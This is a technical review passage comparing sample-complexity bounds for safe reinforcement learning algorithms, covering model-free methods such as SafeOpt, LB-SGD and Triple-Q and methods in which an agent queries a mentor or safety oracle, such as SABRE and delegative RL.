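In practice the agent needs far fewer than 1.47 million steps. Each reading also counts for neighbouring cells within the bandwidth, but the proof assumes that every cell needs 97 readings from its own visits. If each reading served ten cells, 3,880 selections would be enough instead of 38,800. The proof also assumes that every drive takes 38 steps, though two randomly chosen cells on this grid are only about 13 steps apart on average. The agent takes readings throughout each drive, but the proof counts only the one at the end. Murali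 and colleagues' timing comparison on this grid covers runs of 50 to 300 iterations.

The bounds are also a poor guide to which method is more efficient. For the same 400 cells, a prior variance of 1 and the same final interval width, the 2016 theorem for SafeMDP requires more than a trillion measurements, while the bound for CoLSafe-MDP requires 38,800 selections. Most of the difference comes from the factor $300\log^3(t/\delta)$, which later confidence bounds avoid. Yet Murali and colleagues concede that CoLSafe-MDP is less sample-efficient than its Gaussian-process counterparts and needs more iterations to expand the safe set. The Gaussian-process method in their comparison, SNO-MDP with early stopping, used a fixed caution factor of 4.1, which is less conservative than its proof requires.

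## Bounds for model-free agents that have no expert

SafeMDP can reject a state before the agent goes there, because the map shows where each action leads and whether a path leads back. An agent with no map, no simulator and no learned model of the dynamics can't check either. It may infer from its measurements that a nearby square is level, but it doesn't know which action leads there and which leads over a cliff. Most model-free methods therefore look for safe policies instead of safe states.

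A list of numerical parameters determines the policy, such as the stiffness settings of a robot arm or the weights of a neural network. The agent runs one policy for a whole trial, measures, with noise, how safe the trial was, and assumes that similar parameters give similar safety values. The safe set is now a region of parameter space, and the safe seed is at least one policy already known to be safe.

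The algorithm does not have to account for reachability or returnability, because the agent can pick any parameters for its next trial. This requires every trial to begin from the same starting conditions, so someone or something has to bring the robot back each time.

Whether a safe policy visits only safe states depends on how the trial is scored. If the score is the lowest safety value along the trajectory, a safe policy visits only safe states. If the score is an expected total cost, a safe policy may still visit unsafe ones. For example, a policy that collides once every ten episodes meets a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode. Neither score covers states outside the trajectory, so a robot pushed off its usual path has no safety guarantee.

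### SafeOpt and the number of parameters

According to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), SafeOpt (2015) was the first algorithm to combine Gaussian processes, a Lipschitz constant and a growing safe set, and SafeMDP is one of its descendants. SafeOpt uses the same constraint test as SafeMDP, with parameters in place of states. If there are several constraints, a policy must pass the test for each. SafeOpt then runs the most uncertain policy among the expanders and the "maximisers" (the safe policies that could still be the best). It stops when all these policies are known to within $\epsilon$ and the safe set no longer grows.

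Suppose a robot arm has one stiffness setting between 0 and 20, and setting 6 is safe. After some trials at 6, we know with high confidence that the arm's smallest clearance from an obstacle is at least 10 cm. If clearance changes by at most 5 cm per unit of stiffness, every setting from 4 to 8 is safe too, and the arm can try 8 next.

Here, one sample is a whole trial. If a trial lasts 10 seconds and the controller acts 100 times a second, 200 trials take 200,000 environment steps.

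The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of parameters, because each trial certifies only settings that are close to the tested one in every parameter. Suppose one trial covers a fifth of the range of each parameter. Covering the whole space then takes 5 trials with one parameter, 25 with two, 15,625 with six and almost 10 million with ten. SafeOpt doesn't have to cover the whole space, but it must explore the boundary of the safe set. In the experiments of Turchetta and colleagues, SafeOpt wasted more trials with two parameters than with one, because more of the boundary was irrelevant to finding the best setting.

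*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) gives SafeOpt's sample complexity as $\gamma(d)/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is the information capacity. For the most common kernels, $\gamma$ may grow exponentially with $d$, so SafeOpt suits a controller with a few parameters but not a neural network with thousands of weights.

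### Safe regions that do not touch

SafeOpt can also miss the best policy. If stiffness settings between 12 and 15 make the arm oscillate into the obstacle but settings above 15 are safe, no chain of safe trials connects 6 to 16. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by learning backup policies for different states and using them when it tries a policy outside the certified set. However, it has to explore states and parameters together on a coarse grid, which is already hard with more than three state variables and which *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) describes as infeasible for all but the simplest systems.

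GoSafeOpt obtains its backup policies without searching the state space. It alternates between two stages:

- In the local stage it runs SafeOpt and records every state that each safe trial passes through. If policy $a$ went through state $x$ and stayed safe to the end, then $a$ is a valid backup from $x$, however the robot gets there.
- In the global stage it runs the most uncertain policy outside the safe set and monitors the state. As soon as it can't guarantee that the robot will remain in a safe part of the state space, it switches to a backup policy. A trial that ends without a switch shows that the new policy is safe, and local exploration can start again from there.

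The backup argument works only if the constraint applies to the worst moment of the trajectory. If the constraint instead limits accumulated cost, a robot could use up most of the limit before the switch and then exceed it while following the backup. The agent must also know how far the state can move between two readings. This requires some knowledge of the dynamics, though much less than a transition map. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating this distance from controlled experiments or from a simulator if one exists.

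Sukhija and colleagues prove that GoSafeOpt finds the best safe policy under their assumptions, and they ran it on a real robot arm. However, the global stage can still need many trials when there are many parameters, because a trial that triggers a backup rules out only the setting tested. With ten values for each of seven parameters, there could be millions of settings to rule out one by one.

### Following a path inside the safe set

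An agent can improve its policy without mapping the safe set. It can start at the safe policy and repeatedly change the parameters in the direction that improves the reward, while always staying inside the safe set. Usmanova and colleagues do this with log-barrier stochastic gradient descent (LB-SGD). *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) applies LB-SGD to CMDPs without a simulator or a learned model.

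Let $V_0(\theta)$ be the expected reward of the policy with parameters $\theta$, and let $V_i(\theta)$ be its margin on constraint $i$, which must stay at or above zero. LB-SGD maximises

$$B_\eta(\theta) = V_0(\theta) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log V_i(\theta).$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, which gives the method its name. The gradient shows how the barrier pushes back:

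$$\nabla B_\eta(\theta) = \nabla V_0(\theta) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\nabla V_i(\theta)}{V_i(\theta)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, a constraint with a margin of 0.5 has a weight of 0.2 relative to the reward. At a margin of 0.01, its weight is 10, so safety dominates the update. A smaller $\eta$ lets the policy settle closer to the boundary, where the reward is often higher.

The barrier alone doesn't keep the agent safe, because a long step could jump right over it. LB-SGD therefore limits the length of each step to

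$$\min_i \frac{\alpha_i}{2|b_i| + \sqrt{M\alpha_i}},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a lower confidence bound on the current margin, $b_i$ an upper confidence bound on how steeply the margin changes in the direction of the step, and $M$ a known limit on how quickly that slope can change. Such a step uses up at most half of the margin. For a margin of 0.4, a slope of 1 and $M = 0.4$, the longest step is 0.167, which costs at most 0.172 of the margin. At a margin of 0.1 the longest step is only 0.045. A second cap keeps the step short enough for the barrier's gradient to remain a good guide.

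Since each step leaves at least half the margin, the policy never reaches the boundary if the estimates are right. Accurate estimates take more trajectories near the boundary, because the gradient formula divides by the margin. In Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of trajectories needed to estimate the barrier gradient to a given accuracy grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so each update needs 16 times as many trajectories when the margin is halved.

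The proof therefore has to show that the margin doesn't become too small. It assumes that wherever the policy is close to the boundary, some change of parameters moves it away from all nearby constraints at once. The margin then stays above a constant times $\eta$. Without this assumption, the margin could shrink to the order of $e^{-1/\eta}$, which is about 0.00005 for $\eta = 0.1$.

For the algorithm to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, $\eta$ must be roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. Each update then takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ trajectories, and the algorithm needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ updates, so the total sample complexity is on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors.

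Reaching the global optimum requires two more assumptions. The policy must stay random enough to keep exploring, which common policies for discrete actions fail to do as they become deterministic. The policy class must also be rich enough, and any shortfall leaves an error that more samples can't remove.

The general analysis of Usmanova and colleagues doesn't use these assumptions. If the agent can measure gradients directly, it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-7}$ measurements in the general case, $\epsilon^{-6}$ if the problem is convex, and $\epsilon^{-5}$ if it is strongly convex. If it can measure only values, these numbers are multiplied by $d^2$. In the general case, the agent may also end at a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better policy exists.

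LB-SGD's bound grows more slowly than SafeOpt's with the number of parameters, but faster as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Going from 5 to 50 parameters multiplies $d^2$ by 100, but it multiplies the covering number calculated above by more than $10^{31}$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of samples in LB-SGD's bound by 128 in the general case, while the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ in SafeOpt's bound quadruples.

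### How to read the exponents

Halving the permitted error multiplies a sample bound of order $\epsilon^{-p}$ by $2^p$, which is 16 for $\epsilon^{-4}$ and 64 for $\epsilon^{-6}$. If 10,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.2 under both bounds, an error of 0.05 would take 2.56 million samples under the first and about 41 million under the second.

Ni and Kamgarpour compare their result with other policy-gradient methods, which likewise improve a policy by small changes to its parameters:

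| Algorithm | Bound | Factor when $\epsilon$ halves | Needs a simulator | When the constraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 4 | Yes | On average over the run, to within $\epsilon$ |
| C-NPG-PDA | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 16 | No | On average over the run |
| PD-NAC | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 64 | No | On average over the run, to within $\epsilon$ |
| LB-SGD | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 64 | No | For every policy, with high probability |
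| RPG-PD | $\epsilon^{-14}$ | 16,384 | Yes | For the last policy |

They call the gap between C-NPG-PDA and LB-SGD, a factor of $\epsilon^{-2}$ (100 at $\epsilon = 0.1$), "the price of safe exploration". But the table is weak evidence for how many more samples safe exploration needs. PD-NAC has the same exponent as LB-SGD despite a much weaker guarantee, and RPG-PD has a far worse exponent although it uses a simulator. The algorithms also assume different kinds of policy, and all the entries are upper bounds, so a better proof could lower any of them.

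With a single constraint, Ni and Kamgarpour's bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. This exponent may matter more than the exponent of $\epsilon$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the effective horizon from 10 steps to 20 and multiplies the bound by about 4.2 million. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is $10^{44}$.

In a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed safe and needed fewer samples than RPG-PD. RPG-PD and IPO, which is a barrier method like LB-SGD, also stayed safe, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned both methods' step sizes by hand.

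"Safe" in all of this means that the expected constraint holds for each policy the agent runs, which may still visit unsafe states.

### Safe at whatever point learning stops

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents RL-SGF, an algorithm that uses no barrier. RL-SGF estimates the reward gradient, the safety margin and the margin's gradient from a batch of episodes. It then looks for the update that most improves the reward among those that a cautious approximation of the constraint allows. If the current policy is safe and the batch is large enough, the next policy is safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$. A user could therefore stop training at any time and keep the latest policy.

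When updates are small, the required batch grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes. Mestres and colleagues tested navigation with a point that moves among obstacles, and the best possible margin for their settings is about 0.32. The required batch is the larger of two terms, and with small updates and a 95% chance that the next policy is safe, the first term alone is about 290,000 episodes per update. They used 100 episodes per update, and even with 10 they estimated that fewer than 0.4% of the policies were unsafe. They suggest that the bound may be conservative for this environment.

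They state no total sample complexity. Their convergence conditions require a number of updates and a number of episodes per update that together scale as $\epsilon^{-4}$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the update at which the algorithm may stop. This rate isn't comparable to LB-SGD's $\epsilon^{-6}$, because a small update doesn't mean that the reward is near its maximum, and the count leaves out the larger batches that safety may require.

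For the moving point, Mestres and colleagues built a safe initial policy that steers away from each obstacle, which requires knowing where the obstacles are. For a simulated two-wheeled robot, their only safe policy was to stand still, so they started from random parameters that were usually unsafe and let the algorithm recover.

### Bounds that allow violations during learning

Other CMDP algorithms have lower bounds because they permit violations that LB-SGD and RL-SGF try to prevent. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) presents Triple-Q, which uses neither a simulator nor a safe first policy. Triple-Q keeps one table of estimated future reward and another of estimated future "utility", the quantity that must stay above a limit. It also keeps a running total, called a virtual queue, that rises when recent episodes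 fall short of the limit. The higher this total is, the more weight Triple-Q gives to utility when choosing actions.

Triple-Q's total loss of reward relative to the best policy grows as $K^{4/5}$ over $K$ episodes. The average loss per episode therefore falls as $K^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many episodes. Wei and colleagues also prove "zero constraint violation" for the sum over all episodes, which lets a surplus in one episode cancel a shortfall in another. For example, 100 episodes that each fall 0.5 below the required minimum don't count as a violation if 500 later ones each exceed it by 0.1.

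Even this holds only for very large $K$. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, in which the safest policy beats the limit by 1, the theorem's condition requires about $10^{56}$ episodes. With fewer episodes, the theorem doesn't rule out a net violation.

*Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) presents an earlier model-free algorithm, whose bound allows total violations to keep growing, but more slowly than the number of steps $T$. In one version, the bound on lost reward grows as $T^{0.75}$ and the bound on violations as $T^{0.875}$, so ten times as many steps allow about 7.5 times as much violation.

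Vaswani and colleagues obtain much lower sample counts in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022). They find that a CMDP is as easy to solve as an ordinary MDP if the final policy may break the constraint slightly. But they assume a generative model, an oracle that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action (*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, 2025). With such a simulator, the agent can find out what happens at the edge of a cliff without going there, which the rover cannot do.

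Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, remove the simulator but learn a transition model instead. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes with small violations allowed,}\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{with none allowed.}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the distance between the cost limit and the cost of the safest policy. For 100 steps per episode and $\zeta = 10$, the second count is 100 times the first. "None allowed" refers to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. During learning, the algorithm underestimates the costs of actions it has rarely tried, so that it will try them. The theory bounds the resulting violations but does not rule them out.

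### Does safe exploration cost almost nothing?

The title of Huang, Yang and Liang's *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) seems to contradict the high sample complexity of LB-SGD. In reward-free learning, the agent first explores without any reward, and must then be able to compute a good policy for any reward it is given. Huang and colleagues require that, with high probability, every policy used in the exploration phase keeps its expected cost per episode below a limit $\tau$. Ni and Kamgarpour use the same kind of constraint.

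The SWEET algorithm starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at least $\kappa$ below the limit. It is given the cost of every action in every state. It estimates the transition probabilities from the episodes so far and calculates an upper bound on the error in each policy's predicted cost. A new policy is permissible if its predicted cost plus this error bound is below the limit. At first the error bounds are so large that SWEET can run only the baseline. Once they are small enough, it runs the permissible policy with the largest error bound.

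The baseline's spare margin also lets the agent learn about policies that would exceed the cost limit if it ran them in every episode. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the baseline costs 0.05 and a risky policy costs 0.55. An agent that picks the risky policy at random in one episode out of ten has an expected cost of 0.1, so it stays within the limit while collecting data on the risky policy. A constraint that forbids every unsafe state would rule this out, because running the risky policy less often doesn't make it safer in the episodes where it runs.

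For finitely many states and no constraint on the later task, SWEET needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

episodes, compared with $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$ for the best algorithm without safety. $\Delta$ is the distance between the limit and the cost of the safest policy, on a scale where no episode costs more than 1. The two bounds grow at the same rate as $\epsilon$ shrinks, which is the sense in which safety adds nearly nothing. The constants can still be large. With $\Delta = 0.1$, $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the safe bound is 500 times the other. If the later task has a different constraint, which leaves equally little room, the ratio rises to about 10,000.

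The result doesn't settle the model-free case, because SWEET checks whether an untried policy is safe by evaluating it in an estimated model. Data from the baseline and other safe policies improve that model, which can then predict the cost of policies with quite different parameters. LB-SGD can estimate a new policy's safety only from its closeness to one it has already run, so it has to take short steps and measure again after each. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the extra samples near the boundary are due to their algorithm and its analysis or are inherent to safe exploration. A lower bound for the model-free problem would show which, and they list finding one as future work.

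## Bounds on how often an agent must ask an expert

An expert can save an agent many interactions by telling it where the dangers are. But this takes the expert's time, and several theoretical papers bound how much help an agent needs before it can act without it.

### Learning from demonstrations

In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) consider an agent whose teacher first demonstrates the task, for instance by flying a helicopter. Their approach is an alternative to algorithms such as E3, which deliberately steer a system into states for which they have little data. Exploring this way may well crash a helicopter.

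The method is model-based. The agent fits a transition model to the recorded demonstration, computes the best policy under that model and runs it on the real system. If the policy works well, learning stops. Otherwise, the agent adds the new data to the old, refits the model and tries again. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on the paper, describes this procedure.

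The agent needs no separate exploration policy, because it learns enough from trying to perform well. The demonstration makes the model accurate in the states the teacher visits, so the model gives a fair estimate of the teacher's performance. The agent uses the best policy under the model, so its predicted performance is at least as good as the teacher's. If it performs much worse in reality, it must have reached states where the model is wrong, and the failed run provides data about those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is good enough.

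Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm scales polynomially in the number of states, or in the dimension of the state if the dynamics are linear. The final policy performs nearly as well as the teacher. But a failed run may be a crash, for example if the model overestimates how steeply the helicopter can bank and the agent banks too steeply. The bound limits how often this happens but doesn't rule it out.

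### When every step carries a risk

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid even a single catastrophe. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a camera image, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe for the whole run.

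Because the chances of surviving each step multiply, keeping a whole run safe is much harder than keeping the average risk low. If the average risk per step is one over the square root of the number of steps, a run of 10,000 steps has an average risk of 1%, and the chance of surviving all of them is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2\times10^{-44}$. The total risk has to shrink as runs get longer, so the risk per step must fall faster than one over the number of steps.

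Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never observes these chances, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

For these answers to be of use elsewhere, similar inputs must call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$ and $\mu$ is the payoff, then

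$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

With $L = 0.5$, an agent that copies the mentor's action from an input 0.02 away adds at most 0.01 to the risk of that step. The agent does not need to know $L$, though a larger $L$ weakens the guarantee.

Even with this assumption, if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, the regret in the worst case approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

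The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle and zero at the edges. Because the risk is zero at every edge, knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent work out which is safe in the next.

For a run of a million steps with 1,000 queries, the proof uses about 31,600 sections. The agent learns the safe action in at most 1,000 of them and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 484,000 times. With $L = 1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of about 1 in 127,000, so the agent has a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

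### Asking in unfamiliar states

The construction needs a mentor whose policy becomes more complex as the run gets longer, with thousands of switches between the two actions. Real mentors may well be simpler, and Plaut and colleagues have a positive result for simpler mentors. Their agent asks the mentor when the input is unlike any it has asked about before.

Suppose the states are numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent queries the expert only when no earlier query lies within 0.01 of the current state. Any two queried states are then more than 0.01 apart. At most 100 such states fit into the interval, so the agent makes at most 100 queries, however long the run.

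The number of queries needed to cover an $n$-dimensional space grows like $(1/0.01)^n$, which is 10,000 for two dimensions and a trillion for six. SafeOpt has the same difficulty covering a space with trials.

A fixed radius also isn't safe enough for long runs. Suppose the agent picks the wrong action in 1% of steps, and each wrong action has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps, but only about a 0.0045% chance over 100,000 steps. The radius has to shrink as the planned run gets longer, which increases the number of queries.

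The algorithm combines this rule with Hedge, a method for predicting the mentor. Hedge gives a weight to every policy the mentor might have and lowers the weights of those that don't match the mentor's answers. To keep the weights up to date, the agent also queries the mentor at random steps. Hedge limits how often the agent picks a wrong action, and the familiarity rule limits the harm each one can do.

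The rule is slightly stricter than in the 100-query example. An earlier query makes a state familiar only if the mentor took the action that the agent now proposes. If the mentor braked at 0.500 and the agent wants to accelerate at 0.505, it must ask unless the mentor accelerated in another nearby state. The limit of 100 therefore applies to each action separately, and it does not include queries made when the agent proposed a wrong action.

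The result requires that the agent know a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that the class be simple in one of two senses:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. The inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that no small region of the input space is too likely to contain the next input.
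- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of wrong predictions that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. In this case the adversary may choose the inputs freely.

If $T$ is the number of steps, the regret is then at most of the order of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries at most of the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both the regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero, but slowly. With one dimension ($n = 1$) and all constants set to 1, the agent needs $10^{12}$ steps before it queries in only 1% of them. With six dimensions it needs $10^{52}$.

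Plaut and colleagues give a more concrete bound, with no hidden constants, for a mentor whose action depends on a single number and changes at only a few values of it. For example, a driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance has only one switching point. The class of such drivers has an infinite Littlestone dimension, but a separate algorithm works for this class on any sequence of inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, this algorithm makes at most $5g$ queries and has a regret of at most $4LT/g^2$, where the user chooses $g$. With $L = 1$, $T = 10^6$ steps and $g = 31{,}623$, the agent asks the driver at most about 158,000 times, or about one step in six, and its chance of catastrophe exceeds the driver's by at most 0.4 percentage points.

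### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

An agent with a job to do must do more than avoid catastrophe. The 2024 result also compares the agent and mentor on the same inputs, which ignores how the agent's actions affect the inputs it meets next. If a rover drives into a crater, every later state changes, and even the mentor's actions would achieve little from there. Comparing the two inside the crater would therefore make the rover seem to perform about as well as the mentor, even though it caused the crash.

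*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead compares the total rewards the agent and mentor earn when each runs from the same starting state. The agent gets no resets, some mistakes are permanent, and the number of states may be infinite. The agent still learns only from the mentor's actions. It estimates no transition probabilities, so the method is model-free in the strict sense.

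The proof chains together three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. One example is a run of a million steps with $L = 1$ and a policy class with a Littlestone dimension of 10. A dimension of 10 means that a learner told the mentor's action after every step makes at most 10 mistakes.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** The agent checks the mentor's action at only 10,000 random steps. Since it learns from one step in a hundred, the bound on its mistakes rises a hundredfold, to 1,000.
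2. **From few mistakes to low risk.** The agent adds the familiarity rule with a radius of 0.0001. Each mistake then adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, or 0.1 in total. With states between 0 and 1, the rule costs about 10,000 extra queries for each action, plus up to 1,000 where the agent proposed a wrong one.
3. **From low risk to high reward.** Here "catastrophe" means that the agent's next state departs from what the mentor's action would have led to. Until that happens, the agent's run is statistically the same as the mentor's. Afterwards the agent may lose everything, but the probability is at most 0.1. With at most one unit of reward per step, the expected loss is about 100,000 out of a possible million.

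The last reduction requires no change to the algorithm, but it assumes that local generalization holds for the transitions, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to a similar distribution of next states.

With the best choice of radius and query rate, both the lost reward and the number of queries are of the order of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Setting all constants and logarithmic factors to 1 gives these values for a million steps:

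| Dimensions | Queries, 2024 algorithm | Added chance of catastrophe, 2024 algorithm | Queries, 2025 algorithm | Reward lost per step, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 588,000 | 0.35 | 373,000 | 0.37 |

Plaut and colleagues concede that the 2025 bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting from recorded data, as Abbeel and Ng do, so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained the same exponent for infinite state spaces in which every mistake is recoverable. The near-linear growth therefore seems to come more from the size of the space than from the danger of irrecoverable mistakes.

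Two of the assumptions are harder to meet than they look. If a robot's action exactly determines its next position in a continuous space, its inputs aren't smooth, so its mentor's policy must come from a class with a finite Littlestone dimension. This excludes even the driver with one braking distance. The agent must also measure perfectly how far a state is from earlier ones. If risk jumps for spots on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, the distance measure must treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

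### Labels after the episode

A mentor who demonstrates actions must be available when the agent asks. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that instead consults the expert between episodes. SABRE collects states the agent has visited and asks a safety oracle, which may be a person, whether particular actions in those states would be safe. The oracle answers only yes or no.

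These labels are less informative than the rover's measurements. A reading well above the safety limit implies that nearby states are safe too, but a "yes" could come from a state right at the limit. SABRE therefore generalises using a class of candidate safety functions, each of which classifies every action in every state as safe or unsafe. It discards the candidates that contradict a label, and the agent runs only policies that every remaining candidate classifies as safe.

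Suppose a cleaning robot must keep an unknown minimum distance, of up to 1 metre, from a staircase. If the owner says that 0.8 metres is safe and 0.2 metres is not, the safety of the distances in between is still uncertain. SABRE rewards the agent for reaching such uncertain states, using only actions already known to be safe, and asks for labels there. In the proof, each batch of labels halves the chance that the exploring policy meets an uncertain state, until that chance is small enough. Ten halvings reduce it by a factor of about 1,000.

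This is why the number of labels grows so slowly with accuracy. For a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best safe one, Bennett and colleagues bound the labels by the order of

$$A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{VC}\,\log\frac1\epsilon\,\log\frac1\delta,$$

again ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode, $\delta$ the permitted probability of missing the target, and $d_{VC}$ the VC dimension of the safety class. The number $d_\Pi$ measures how many policies it takes to cover everything that safe policies can reach, and $d_\theta$ measures how quickly labels shrink the disagreement.

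The bound on episodes is much larger than the bound on labels. It depends on which ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm SABRE uses, and it grows as $H^8S^4A/\epsilon^2$ with a standard algorithm for finitely many states $S$. Tightening $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the bound on labels and multiplies the bound on episodes by 10,000. Doubling the length of episodes multiplies the bound on labels by 4 and the bound on episodes by 256.

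In a small simulated task with five-step episodes, SABRE reached a near-optimal policy within 7,000 episodes and took no unsafe action. It asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met. Bennett and colleagues designed the task so that the agent learns about safety faster on a low-reward path than on the high-reward path, which favours an algorithm that explores for safety first. They used a popular learning algorithm that has no proven sample bound, so the experiment doesn't test the bound on episodes.

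The safety guarantee holds with certainty, but only if the class contains the true safety function and the agent starts with a policy that is always safe. For the cleaning robot, standing still is such a policy. If the true boundary is curved and the class contains only straight lines, the agent may become certain of a line that puts part of the unsafe region on the safe side. Bennett and colleagues call this a major limitation.

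### Delegating single actions

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent hand over one action at a time to an advisor, then observe the advisor's action and the next state. There are no resets, and the danger is a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer get as much reward in the long run. The level crater floor is a trap if the rewards lie outside the crater, even though nothing breaks there.

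In every state, the advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. An advisor who usually takes safe but suboptimal actions still qualifies, and the agent can end up performing far better than the advisor. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent matches the mentor.

The agent learns a model, starting from a finite list of hypotheses that each describe the environment and the advisor's habits. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a short interval. Before each action, it checks the action against the hypotheses it hasn't discarded. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the action can't lead into a trap, because the advisor never takes actions that do. If the advisor would never take the action under at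 least one of them, the agent delegates to the advisor.

Kosoy's bounds depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, which gives an effective horizon of $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The lost reward is on the order of $T^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is on the order of $T^{1/4}$. If the horizon is a million steps and the constants are 1, the agent delegates about 32 times, compared with 32,000 queries for the 2025 algorithm in one dimension.

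Most of this difference comes from what the agent knows at the start. A list of hypotheses that includes the truth is far more informative than a distance measure, and the constants grow quickly with the length of the list. With ten hypotheses, five actions, an advisor who acts optimally at least a tenth of the time, and recoverable errors that lose about ten steps' reward, the bound on lost reward exceeds the total reward for horizons shorter than about 380 million steps. This figure assumes that Kosoy's unspecified overall constant is 1.

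### If the expert errs or is away

All the safety guarantees for querying, labelling and delegation rely on the expert. Human supervisors make mistakes, at rates that studies have measured, and the effect of a mistake depends on the method.

Plaut and colleagues' agents inherit the mentor's risk. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per step has a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, but only a 0.005% chance of surviving a million. An agent with almost no regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this and argue that high-stakes applications are perhaps best avoided without a mentor who is almost always safe. The proofs also require the mentor's policy to be fixed. A tired mentor who brakes in one state but forgets to in an identical one violates this requirement, and the agent may reuse the wrong answer in similar states.

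SABRE is more fragile, because one wrong label can permanently remove the true safety function. Suppose the cleaning robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the stairs and the owner wrongly labels 0.3 metres as safe. SABRE discards every candidate distance above 0.3, including the right one, and then treats everything beyond 0.3 metres as certainly safe. If the owner errs on 1% of labels, the chance that 300 labels are all correct is 5%. A majority vote of three people with independent errors raises that chance to about 91% but triples the number of labels needed. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since people tend to misjudge the same difficult cases.

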